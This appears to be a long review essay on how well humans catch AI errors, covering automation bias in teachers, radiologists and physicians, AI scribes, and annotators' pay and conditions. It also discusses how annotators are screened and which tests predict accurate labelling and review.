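Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's answer. Researchers can measure it by comparing people who see a wrong answer from an AI with people who see no answer, or who see the same wrong answer from a person.

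In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an algorithm had. The proposed mark was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers who saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those who saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

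When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an algorithm ended up 1.59 points away, about 14% further. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair mark if it was attributed to a colleague and 1.81 if it was attributed to an algorithm. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

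A teacher who accepted the proposed mark would have been three points off. On average, the teachers removed between about a third and a half of that error, regardless of who they thought had made it. But they could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers on the list. The experiment tested whether teachers would overrule a visibly wrong mark, which is much easier than finding a hidden error.

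It is unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh algorithm. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They collected these ratings after the teachers gave their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

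An older experiment found a much larger effect among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

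| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists more than half the time. But the drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm compared with using no AI, because correct suggestions would have improved some of the ratings in the first column. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since it may be only one step from the correct one.

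Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect who took part.

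AI can also introduce errors that no single decision reveals. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between job candidates. They showed little bias on their own, but when researchers gave them severely biased recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, their choices matched the recommendations about 90% of the time. Someone reviewing one choice at a time might find each reasonable, because the bias is a pattern across many choices.

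Some experts give AI too little weight instead. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, even though the two overlapped.

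These results are compatible with the mammography experiment, because people can give an AI too little weight overall and still make serious mistakes by following it when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' figures for wrong suggestions leave out the cases the AI got right, so they cannot show whether the radiologists would have done better overall by ignoring it.

Automation bias also makes agreement between reviewers a less reliable measure of accuracy, because several reviewers may accept the same wrong suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that studies reporting high-quality labels from this kind of work often measured quality by agreement, so they may have overestimated it.

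### When people make good work worse

Reviewers who distrust an AI or want to contribute something may change AI answers that were better than their own. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found signs of this in a trial at Yale with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant did a professional task, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, either without AI or with one of 13 language models assigned at random. Experienced people from the same field graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so they had a strong reason to do well.

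On writing and analysis tasks that needed no outside tools, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it. Which model they used did not seem to matter, even though the models' own scores on the same tasks varied widely. The weaker models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and people using them did better than that. The best models scored above 6 alone, but people using them still averaged about 4.35, so they would probably have scored higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

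The grades do not measure how many errors people missed or introduced. Participants worked with a chatbot from the start instead of reviewing a finished draft. Some may have given it only part of the task, or asked it for advice and written the answer themselves. In an online summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali acknowledges that the reason people failed to benefit from better models is unknown, and that the experiment was not designed to find it. One reader replied that the results for individual models were noisy, and that removing either of two outliers might change the conclusion. The finding about better models is therefore less certain than the finding that AI helped people overall.

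Professional translators did benefit from better models. Merali (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 translators complete 1,800 tasks. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model. One possible reason for the difference is that a translator can compare every sentence with the original, whereas a consultant revising a report has nothing as definite to check it against.

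### Medical notes before and after review

Two rounds of review removed nearly all the errors from a set of dictated medical notes. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health organizations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version of the note with their own transcript, which they made by replaying the recording at different speeds. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, the bill or a lawsuit.

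| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

If nobody introduced new errors, the transcriptionists removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. The notes that reached the doctors contained only about one such error per 2,700 words, so the low-prevalence effect may have contributed to the doctors' lower hit rate, but the transcriptionists had probably also removed the errors that were easiest to see.

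One error that survived both rounds involved oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor had dictated a dose every four hours as needed for pain, but the software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The shortened instruction still reads like a normal prescription, but the patient could take far more of the drug as a result. Omissions made up 35% of all errors in the software's text and 41% of those in the signed notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

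The true error rates were probably a little higher. When two of the researchers' annotators checked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had marked. Most of the missed errors were minor differences in wording. The software was much simpler than current AI, since it only transcribed what the doctor said.

Doctors did far worse in a simulation with replies drafted by generative AI. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, as Epocrates reports, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing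 an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Those figures imply that the physicians missed 65% to 75% of the errors, close to the rate for the programmers, who left about 60% of silent faults in an agent's code. Since 22% of the drafts contained errors, about 16% of the replies were still wrong after review. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The figures depend heavily on the four errors the researchers chose, and the physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies.

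The transcriptionists may have done so much better partly because editing was their whole job and because transcriptionists can normally check the text against the recording. The physicians had to notice for themselves that a fluent reply did not fit the patient's situation.

### AI scribes and other tools in everyday use

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are closer to current practice than dictation software. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 drafts for errors and possible patient harm. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors. One faulty draft recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it, and another gave the wrong dose of a diabetes drug.

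The remaining 5.3% counts errors that physicians noticed in drafts and could then correct, so it is not the error rate after review. The errors that stayed in patients' records were the ones physicians did not notice, and so could not report. Physicians also signed nearly 15% of notes without edits, but they may have read those notes and found nothing to correct.

Records of what clinicians change have the same limitation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 real consultations and found that clinicians mostly edited clinical facts, including orders for tests and procedures, symptoms and prescriptions, and changed wording and style much less often. This is good evidence that they were reading for substance, but it does not show how many wrong facts they left in place. Some of the edits also added detail to drafts that were already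 correct.

People who use AI drafts to improve their own work may also avoid some of these problems. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a study at Yale School of Medicine in which first-year students wrote notes and then revised them using AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom, but the students' revised notes were generally as good as their originals. Perhaps writing their own version first made them less likely to overlook what the AI had omitted.

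Measuring the residual error rate in everyday use requires rechecking a random sample of approved work by a more reliable method, as Zhou and colleagues did with the recordings. If an organization rechecks 1,000 approved outputs and finds 20 errors, its residual error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. Planting known errors in the queue is cheaper, but it measures only the miss rate. The organization would still need to know how often real errors occur, and whether they are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

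Counting known failures is not enough to estimate how many AI errors remain after human review. An invented case that a judge finds in a court filing has survived whatever review the lawyer did. But a list of such filings gives no error rate without the number of AI-assisted filings lawyers submitted and the number of invented cases that went unnoticed. Successful appeals against a platform's moderation decisions are just as hard to interpret, because people appeal only some decisions and nobody is likely to appeal when a harmful post stays up.

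### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The studies measure remaining errors differently. A medical note is still wrong if the reviewer fixes 30 errors but misses one, so the share of faulty notes can be high even when the share of surviving errors is low. A teacher's mark can be partly corrected, but a physician's reply counted as a failure unless the physician had dealt with the error adequately. In the experiments, researchers also chose how many errors to include and how hard to make them, and an average across the studies would mostly reflect those choices.

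| Study | Result | What the result measures | Why it cannot be combined with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 31% to 82% of errors caught | Hit rate for different types of wrong figure | Most of the scored figures were wrong, and the rate depends on the mix of error types |
| Goulas and colleagues | 22% larger gap | Distance from the fair mark when a harsh mark came from an algorithm instead of a colleague | It compares two sources of advice and is not a miss rate |
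| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 20% to 46% correct | Accuracy of mammogram ratings when the AI's suggestion was wrong | It leaves out the cases in which the suggestion was right |
| University of Washington | About 90% of choices | How often people followed severely biased recommendations | Bias is a pattern across choices, so no single choice counts as an error |
| Merali | About 4.35 out of 7 | Quality of work that people did with a chatbot | Graders did not count errors, and participants were not approving finished drafts |
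| Biro and colleagues, in Epocrates | 65% to 75% of physicians | Share who did not adequately fix a given faulty reply | It rests on four planted errors and 20 physicians |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7.8% of notes | Signed notes with at least one clinically significant error | It counts whole notes after two rounds of review |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | 5.3% of notes | Drafts in which physicians reported a serious error | It describes drafts before correction and omits errors that physicians missed |

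## Who does this work now, and how are they chosen?

In late 2026, annotators earn from a few cents per task to several hundred dollars an hour. The lowest pay is on crowd platforms and at outsourcing firms in low-wage countries. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes how outsourced workers in Kenya helped make ChatGPT less toxic. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between five and 25 US cents per task. AFP also reports that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the local minimum wage, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The sociologist Antonio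 Casilli interviewed workers from 30 countries and found that they are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education.

Raters in the United States, who score search results or chatbot answers, earn more. Casilli's blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's AI. They gave starting wages of $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters". *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes a survey of 160 American data workers. The median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The report makes a case for the workers' right to bargain collectively, and its survey may have reached more dissatisfied workers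 than a random sample would.

People with degrees or professional experience can earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) gives $100 or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 for attorneys. Many listings offer less. Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, offered $30 to $50 an hour in 2025 for experts in subjects such as biology. Companies usually hire these professionals as contractors (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026), and a project may last only a few days, so advertised rates are a poor guide to annual income.

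The work varies less than the pay. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents to describe what OpenAI's chatbot raters do. They pick a task from a dashboard, read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique several possible replies. One guide's standard for style is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so two careful raters could easily disagree. Professionals may also write the standards. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project run by Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. Several hundred people worked on tasks that each took hours. They wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

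Most people in these accounts took the work because they needed the money. Bianet lists laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, graduates with advanced degrees and full-time workers who want extra income. One of the Mercor contractors (pseudonym Katya) had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of it. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a Canadian graduate who spent four or five months looking for an entry-level media job before joining xAI to train its chatbot, Grok. Flexibility is another reason people take the work, according to the union's report. None of these people seem to have chosen the job because they were good at checking long runs of similar items, so the selection process has to test for that skill.

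Output reviewers often skip that process altogether, because their employers hired them to treat patients or write code.

### Approval ratings and improvised tests

Crowd platforms let clients filter workers by their record. On Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rating is the percentage of submitted tasks that earlier clients accepted. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who commission data work, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk, and found that they set different thresholds for this rating. One considered anything above 95% good, while others insisted on 98% or 99%. Some also required a minimum number of completed tasks, which ranged from 50 to 1,000. The client who wanted 98% required only 50 tasks, so a worker with 50 tasks would have been excluded after two rejections, while a worker with 1,000 could have had 20 and still qualified.

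A worker's rating also depends on how carefully earlier clients checked the work. One participant accepted almost everything and rejected only deliberate attempts to "poison the data". Other clients have rejected sound work to avoid paying for it. A worker whose rating is damaged may have to take very low-paid tasks to rebuild it.

Few participants knew much about the people they hired. Several pictured "the general public", and one had "no idea" who was doing the tasks. They still worried about cheats and improvised ways to guard against them. One used a keylogger, because very fast clicking might mean the worker was a bot. Another posted tasks during British, Australian and American working hours to attract workers from those countries. Some looked for suspicious patterns in the answers or trusted their instincts. One rejected submissions completed much faster than the team's own trials,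 although people who draw boxes around objects all day will be faster than a researcher who has drawn only a few.

Rothschild and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that the tests used to screen workers measure what clients want to know. Most clients did not pay workers for time spent on screening. The interviews took place in late 2022 and early 2023. Because 38 of the 52 participants were commissioning research, large labelling companies may be more systematic.

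Some participants also rejected answers that differed from the majority's. This catches people who click at random, but it also penalises those who notice something most people miss. In the study by Epping and colleagues, most people often missed the rare cancerous cells.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested the effect of selecting Mechanical Turk workers by approval rating. Workers marked the words that supported a given answer, such as those that made a film review positive. The instructions warned that the researchers would reject any submission with no words marked. In one of the two tasks, about 17% of submissions from workers with ratings above 80% were empty, compared with about 1.7% from those with ratings above 95%.

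A high rating therefore screened out many people who had not read the instructions, but it did not guarantee good labels. At every rating level, Chiang and Lee found workers who had marked only the first word, missed obviously important words, or picked mostly punctuation and words like "the". Some workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" status, which Amazon grants for a strong record, also produced consistently poor labels. Chiang and Lee judged the labels by looking through them, so they give no error rate for each level. Still, one client in Rothschild and colleagues' study had worked out that paying extra for Masters was cheaper overall because their results were so much better.

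### What research papers report

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how language-technology researchers choose annotators, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On papers that people had already coded, the model matched the agreed answers 87.5% of the time for both annotator screening and annotator training.

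| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used crowd workers | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Used another specified group, such as students or hired experts | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Used annotators with specialised knowledge | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| Reported any training | 12.9% | 21.0% |

Researchers reported some quality screening for roughly half of the crowdsourced tasks in the earlier period and about seven in ten in the later one. That is an improvement, but much of the screening may be the same filter that Chiang and Lee found insufficient, because the instructions for the extraction model give a 95% acceptance rate in previous jobs as the typical example. The analysis recorded screening only for crowd workers, so it doesn't show whether anyone tested the growing number of students and experts.

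Over the whole period, researchers reported training for 18.7% of tasks, even though calibration sessions, trial rounds and previous experience with the labelling tool all counted as training. Some projects probably trained people without mentioning it. The gaps in reporting were larger in studies where people judged the output of AI models, which is the kind of annotation closest to output review.

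### Interviews with an AI

Companies that recruit professionals rely more on credentials and interviews. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, every Mercor candidate completes a 20-minute video interview with an AI. It asks about the candidate's résumé and follows up on the answers to assess expertise, reasoning and communication. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles also require a written exercise analysing AI responses with a rubric.

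A male voice called Melvin interviewed Katya, asking specific questions about her career. A few weeks later she received an offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, describes ten applications and 20 unpaid hours of tests before its writer got a first contract in September 2025. One question required an opinion of some mediocre AI-written paragraphs about a soldier sniffing a scented letter.

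A question like that at least involves judging AI output, but the weaknesses were apparently easy to see. To test whether someone notices near-correct outputs, the recruiter would need a passage that read well and contained an error. Most of the methods test the demands of the job only indirectly:

| Method | Attention over a long session | Consistent use of rules | Noticing near-correct outputs |
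|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | Partly, since it covers many past tasks | Only if past clients checked for it | Only if past clients noticed the errors |
| Attention check | Catches people who are not reading | No | No |
| Short task with known answers | No | Yes, if it includes difficult cases | Yes, if it includes such outputs |
| Degree or professional licence | No | No | Shows relevant knowledge, not checking skill |
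| AI-run interview | No | No | Only if the questions include such outputs |
| Written exercise with a rubric | No | Partly | Possibly, depending on the examples |

The short task is the most promising of these, but clients have a reason to keep it easy. A subtle question may exclude honest workers who make one mistake, and those workers may not have been paid for answering it. One participant in the study by Rothschild and colleagues tried to be fair by writing checks where "you can only get them wrong if you're literally not reading".

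A 20-minute interview cannot show how someone performs after two hours of work. To learn that, a recruiter would have to compare the person's performance at the beginning and end of a long session, or look at results from the job itself.

Credentials don't guarantee that a reviewer will find an error, since the physicians who missed most of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients were all qualified. Some firms look for particular cognitive traits instead, for example by recruiting autistic and other neurodivergent people.

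### Working conditions and the quality of labels

Even well-chosen annotators may do poor work if they have too little time or guidance. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some employers set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such estimates felt they were often too short for accurate work. The survey did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show how many errors the time limits caused. But the complaint is plausible, because annotators in Rechkemmer and colleagues' video experiment needed to rewind far more often when the rules had extra conditions.

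Clients may not know how long a task should take. Among the participants who told Rothschild and colleagues how they estimated task time, 12 made a rough guess, nine asked colleagues to try the task, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers.

Workers also complained to the union about unclear evaluation and unpaid training. If annotators don't learn which labels the client considered wrong, they can't correct a misunderstanding and may repeat the same mistake for weeks. Unpaid training gives people a reason to rush through the instructions. Katya's managers never told her whose AI she was training or what the data was for, and without that information it can be hard to guess what a client wants in a borderline case.

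Unpaid waiting reduces the effective hourly wage. Two-thirds of the union's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who earns the median $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages less than $12 an hour.

Sudden loss of work may harm quality more directly, because it encourages people to work when they are tired. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. The job was to judge whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Worried that this project might end suddenly too, she kept working until she had to sleep. This is one case,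 but any contractor who expects the work to run out has the same reason to skip breaks.

### Trainers who use AI to do the work

Some annotators use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI. Two said people had lost their jobs for it, and one reported seeing colleagues use AI "all the time". Another admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

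These accounts are good evidence that the practice occurs, but they don't establish how common it is. Nobody gave Cox a rate, and people who hide their use of AI well don't appear in the stories of dismissals.

An annotator who submits a chatbot's critique saves effort and loses the job only if someone notices, so the incentives favour people who can hide their use of AI. The contractors who check their colleagues' work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Their instructions ban detection software as unreliable and forbid them to tell an annotator why they suspect AI, because that would make it easier to hide. Someone who rewrites the chatbot's text and waits before submitting would probably escape notice, while someone who writes quickly and fluently without AI might attract suspicion. Keeping the signs secret may help to catch cheats, but it leaves honest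 annotators less certain of how their employer judges them.

Boredom seems to matter as well as money. The contractor who shared the termination letter had wanted "a little boost" and "felt no joy in the work". Stricter checks might have deterred this person but would not have made the task more interesting.

The study by Nakamura and colleagues suggested that AI labels are not necessarily worse than human ones. But when a developer pays for human reactions to a chatbot and gets AI labels instead, the model that produced them may have the same blind spots as the chatbot.

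A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the share of correct choices falls to 77%. If that rater instead tries to pick the worse answer, and can tell the answers apart as well as the others can, it falls to 74%. The damage is small as long as such raters are rare, but it would be larger on any item whose only rater was one of them. A test of ability would not screen out people who deliberately pick the worse answer, because they need the same skill to identify it.

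## Which abilities and traits predict accurate labelling and review?

People differ widely in how well they find rare targets. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues with 40 volunteers, three people found none of the targets and eight found all of them. The psychologists Chad Peltier and Mark Becker describe this result in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, where they asked whether quick tests could identify good searchers in advance.

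In one study, 141 students looked for a letter T among lopsided Ls on screens of 24 letters. A T appeared on 27 of 270 screens (10%) in the main task and on 27 of 54 (50%) in a shorter version. The students found 58% of the Ts when they were common and 40% when they were rare. When Ts were rare, the students also gave up sooner on screens without one, after an average of 4.9 seconds instead of 6.5.

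The students then took tests of memory, vigilance and attention. In the memory test, they saw four to eight coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then had to say whether one had changed colour. In the vigilance test, they watched 410 letters over 15 minutes and pressed a button whenever an X followed an A. The attention test measured how much faster they responded when an arrow pointed to the correct place than to the wrong one. Finally, they filled in a 20-question personality questionnaire.

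Peltier and Becker correlated each score with accuracy on rare targets, defined as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means there is no such link. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance, or differences between people, that a test accounts for.

| Test | Correlation with accuracy on rare targets | Variance explained by this test alone |
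|---|---|---|
| Search with common targets | 0.67 | 45% |
| Visual memory | 0.29 | 8% |
| Vigilance | 0.29 | 8% |
| Attention control | 0.28 | 8% |
| Intelligence/openness | −0.19 | 4% |
| Extraversion | −0.12 (not significant) | 1% |

A model with five of these predictors (all but intelligence/openness) explained 52% of the variance, and the short search test accounted for most of that. The published correlations imply that the memory, vigilance and attention tests, which took about 40 minutes in total, would together have explained only about 18%. At the students' average speeds, the 54 scored search screens took less than five minutes, and practice took about as long again.

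If scores follow bell curves, about 73% of the people an employer picked from the top half on the search test would also be in the top half at finding rare targets. The figure would be 59% for a test with a correlation of 0.29, and 50% if the employer picked people at random.

Good searchers mostly seem to have searched for longer. Accuracy on rare targets correlated at 0.79 with the time students spent on screens without a target. Students who did well on the short test also raised fewer false alarms on the long one, so they were not just more willing to report a target.

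The result shows that a few minutes with common targets can stand in for a much longer test with rare ones. Because the short test and the main task used the same letters in the same sitting, it does not show that searching for letters predicts performance in a different job. The vigilance test is also weak evidence about performance over a long shift, since students did slightly better in the last quarter of the test than in the first.

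### Introversion or openness?

Peltier and Becker list introversion among their five predictors, but the evidence for it is weak. The only personality trait with a significant correlation was what they label intelligence/openness, and people who scored higher on it did slightly worse. Extraversion came closest to statistical significance when the researchers combined all five personality traits with the ability tests, but it still narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off (p = 0.051).

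They then dropped the other four traits and ran the model again, which lowered the value for extraversion to 0.009. Retesting the most promising trait on the same people makes the result look stronger than it is. Introversion is still a reasonable candidate, because an earlier review of 53 studies found that introverts did better on tasks requiring sustained attention. But adding it to the model raised the explained variance only from about 50% to 52%, so an employer who rejected extraverts on this basis would lose many good searchers for almost no benefit.

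### Tests that look less like the job

If letter search measured a general talent for finding things, it should also predict how well people inspect baggage. Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019), in *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, gave both tasks to 128 students and 112 professional airport screeners. The X-ray targets were only guns and knives, so that students could recognise them without training.

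Performance on letter search and X-ray inspection correlated at 0.34 among students and 0.35 among professionals, so letter search explained about 12% of the variance in X-ray inspection. Correcting for measurement error in both tasks would raise the correlation only to about 0.45. Tests of visual processing, such as picking out a figure from a cluttered background, predicted X-ray inspection slightly better than letter search did, with correlations of about 0.4 in both groups. For a test of general reasoning, the correlations were 0.28 among students and 0.25 among professionals.

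On average, students and professionals were equally good at finding letters, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.0, but on X-rays the professionals scored 2.6 on a similar scale and the students 1.6. An airport that hired by letter search would have considered the two groups equally promising. The professionals had been both selected and trained, so selection, training or both could explain the gap, though their years of experience did not significantly predict their scores. Donnelly and colleagues report that differences in screeners' sensitivity persist over time, but that learning what prohibited items look like matters more.

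Asking people about themselves is easier than testing them, but it predicts even less. Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues (2015), in *XRIndex*, developed a ten-item questionnaire to identify promising baggage screeners because a security firm had struggled to find enough staff for the London Olympics. They started with questions about attention to detail from an autism questionnaire, then kept or added those whose answers best matched performance on an X-ray task. People who said they noticed patterns and liked numbers did slightly better. People who said they were good at remembering phone numbers and birthdays tended to do slightly worse, which is hard to explain. The final score therefore subtracts the memory answers from the pattern answers.

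The questionnaire explained 7% of the variance in accuracy among 215 volunteers in Italy, whose results had helped determine which questions to keep. Among 249 new volunteers in Britain, it explained 8% of the variance in accuracy but only 3% in sensitivity (d′). Someone who scores 5 would correctly judge about 4.4 more bags in every 100 than someone who scores −5. Rusconi and colleagues calculate the gain as 8.7 bags, but that figure is the gain in hit rate minus false-alarm rate, which is about twice the gain in correctly judged bags. Only about one person in ten scores as high as 5, and about one in ten as low as −5.

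The X-ray task itself, which had 60 images and took less than ten minutes, measured something more lasting. When 93 of the British volunteers repeated it about three weeks later, their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.72. Their response thresholds were also fairly stable (0.56), so some people seem to be habitually more inclined than others to call something a threat. These correlations compare people's results on the same images, so they can't show how well the task would predict anyone's performance at an airport. The questionnaire has an additional weakness in hiring, because job applicants, unlike the volunteers, would have something to gain from describing themselves as fascinated by patterns.

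### Education and knowledge in text labelling

Text annotators need to interpret language and rules, so education or subject knowledge might matter more than visual skill. Nakamura and colleagues looked for such effects among the 165 crowd workers in their study of 14 political labelling tasks. At first, some traits seemed to help. Workers who followed political news at least a few times a week agreed with the student coders about six percentage points more often than other workers did, and graduates agreed about five points more often than non-graduates.

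However, each worker did only one task, and some tasks were much harder than others, so a trait could look helpful just because more of the people who had it happened to get an easy task. When the researchers compared workers within the same task and considered all the traits together, the advantage shrank to about two points for news readers and three for graduates, and neither was statistically significant. Political knowledge and time spent on the survey did not reliably predict agreement either.

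This result is weak evidence that the traits make no difference. The margin of error for education is wide enough to include a benefit of about ten points. The measures were also crude, with political knowledge tested by a single question about party manifestos. The researchers had planned to record how long each worker spent on each text, but could recover only the total time for the survey. The result does show that a degree is a poor filter for this kind of work, since any benefit was too small or too inconsistent to detect.

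### Why a search test can work when education does not

Peltier and Becker used people's performance on one task to predict their performance on a similar one, while Nakamura and colleagues asked about people's backgrounds, so the two results do not conflict. Nobody gave the crowd workers a short labelling test with known answers, so we can't tell from the study whether one would have worked.

The crowd workers' scores were also too noisy to reveal modest differences in ability. Each person labelled 20 texts and agreed with the students about 65% of the time on average. With so few texts, luck alone would typically move a person's score by about ten percentage points in either direction. By comparison, Peltier and Becker had 324 scored screens for each student.

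Many of the texts could not have separated good annotators from bad ones. The sample included as many contested texts as easy ones, and the three students were split on 108 of the 280. On those, even a perfect annotator could agree with at most two of the students. The letter search, by contrast, had a definite correct answer every time, because each screen either contained a T or did not.

Finally, the workers were a fairly uniform group: all were native English speakers with approval ratings of at least 95%, and the researchers had removed people who failed attention checks. Screening like this makes the traits it selects for look less predictive than they are. If a test has a correlation of 0.67 with later performance and a company hires only the top-scoring half, the correlation among those hired would fall to about 0.48. A correlation of 0.29 would fall to about 0.18, which a small study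 could easily miss.

Background may matter more when the annotator needs knowledge that the codebook leaves out. In the experiment on silent faults in code, for example, participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed more faults than beginners.

### When experts do better than lay annotators

Several lay annotators can often match an expert on straightforward items. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared an expert with German-speaking crowd workers who labelled TikTok material for hate speech. The expert chose the same label as the majority of workers on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of the items where the workers were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more (an average of 0.65 after correction for chance) than the workers agreed with one another (0.47).

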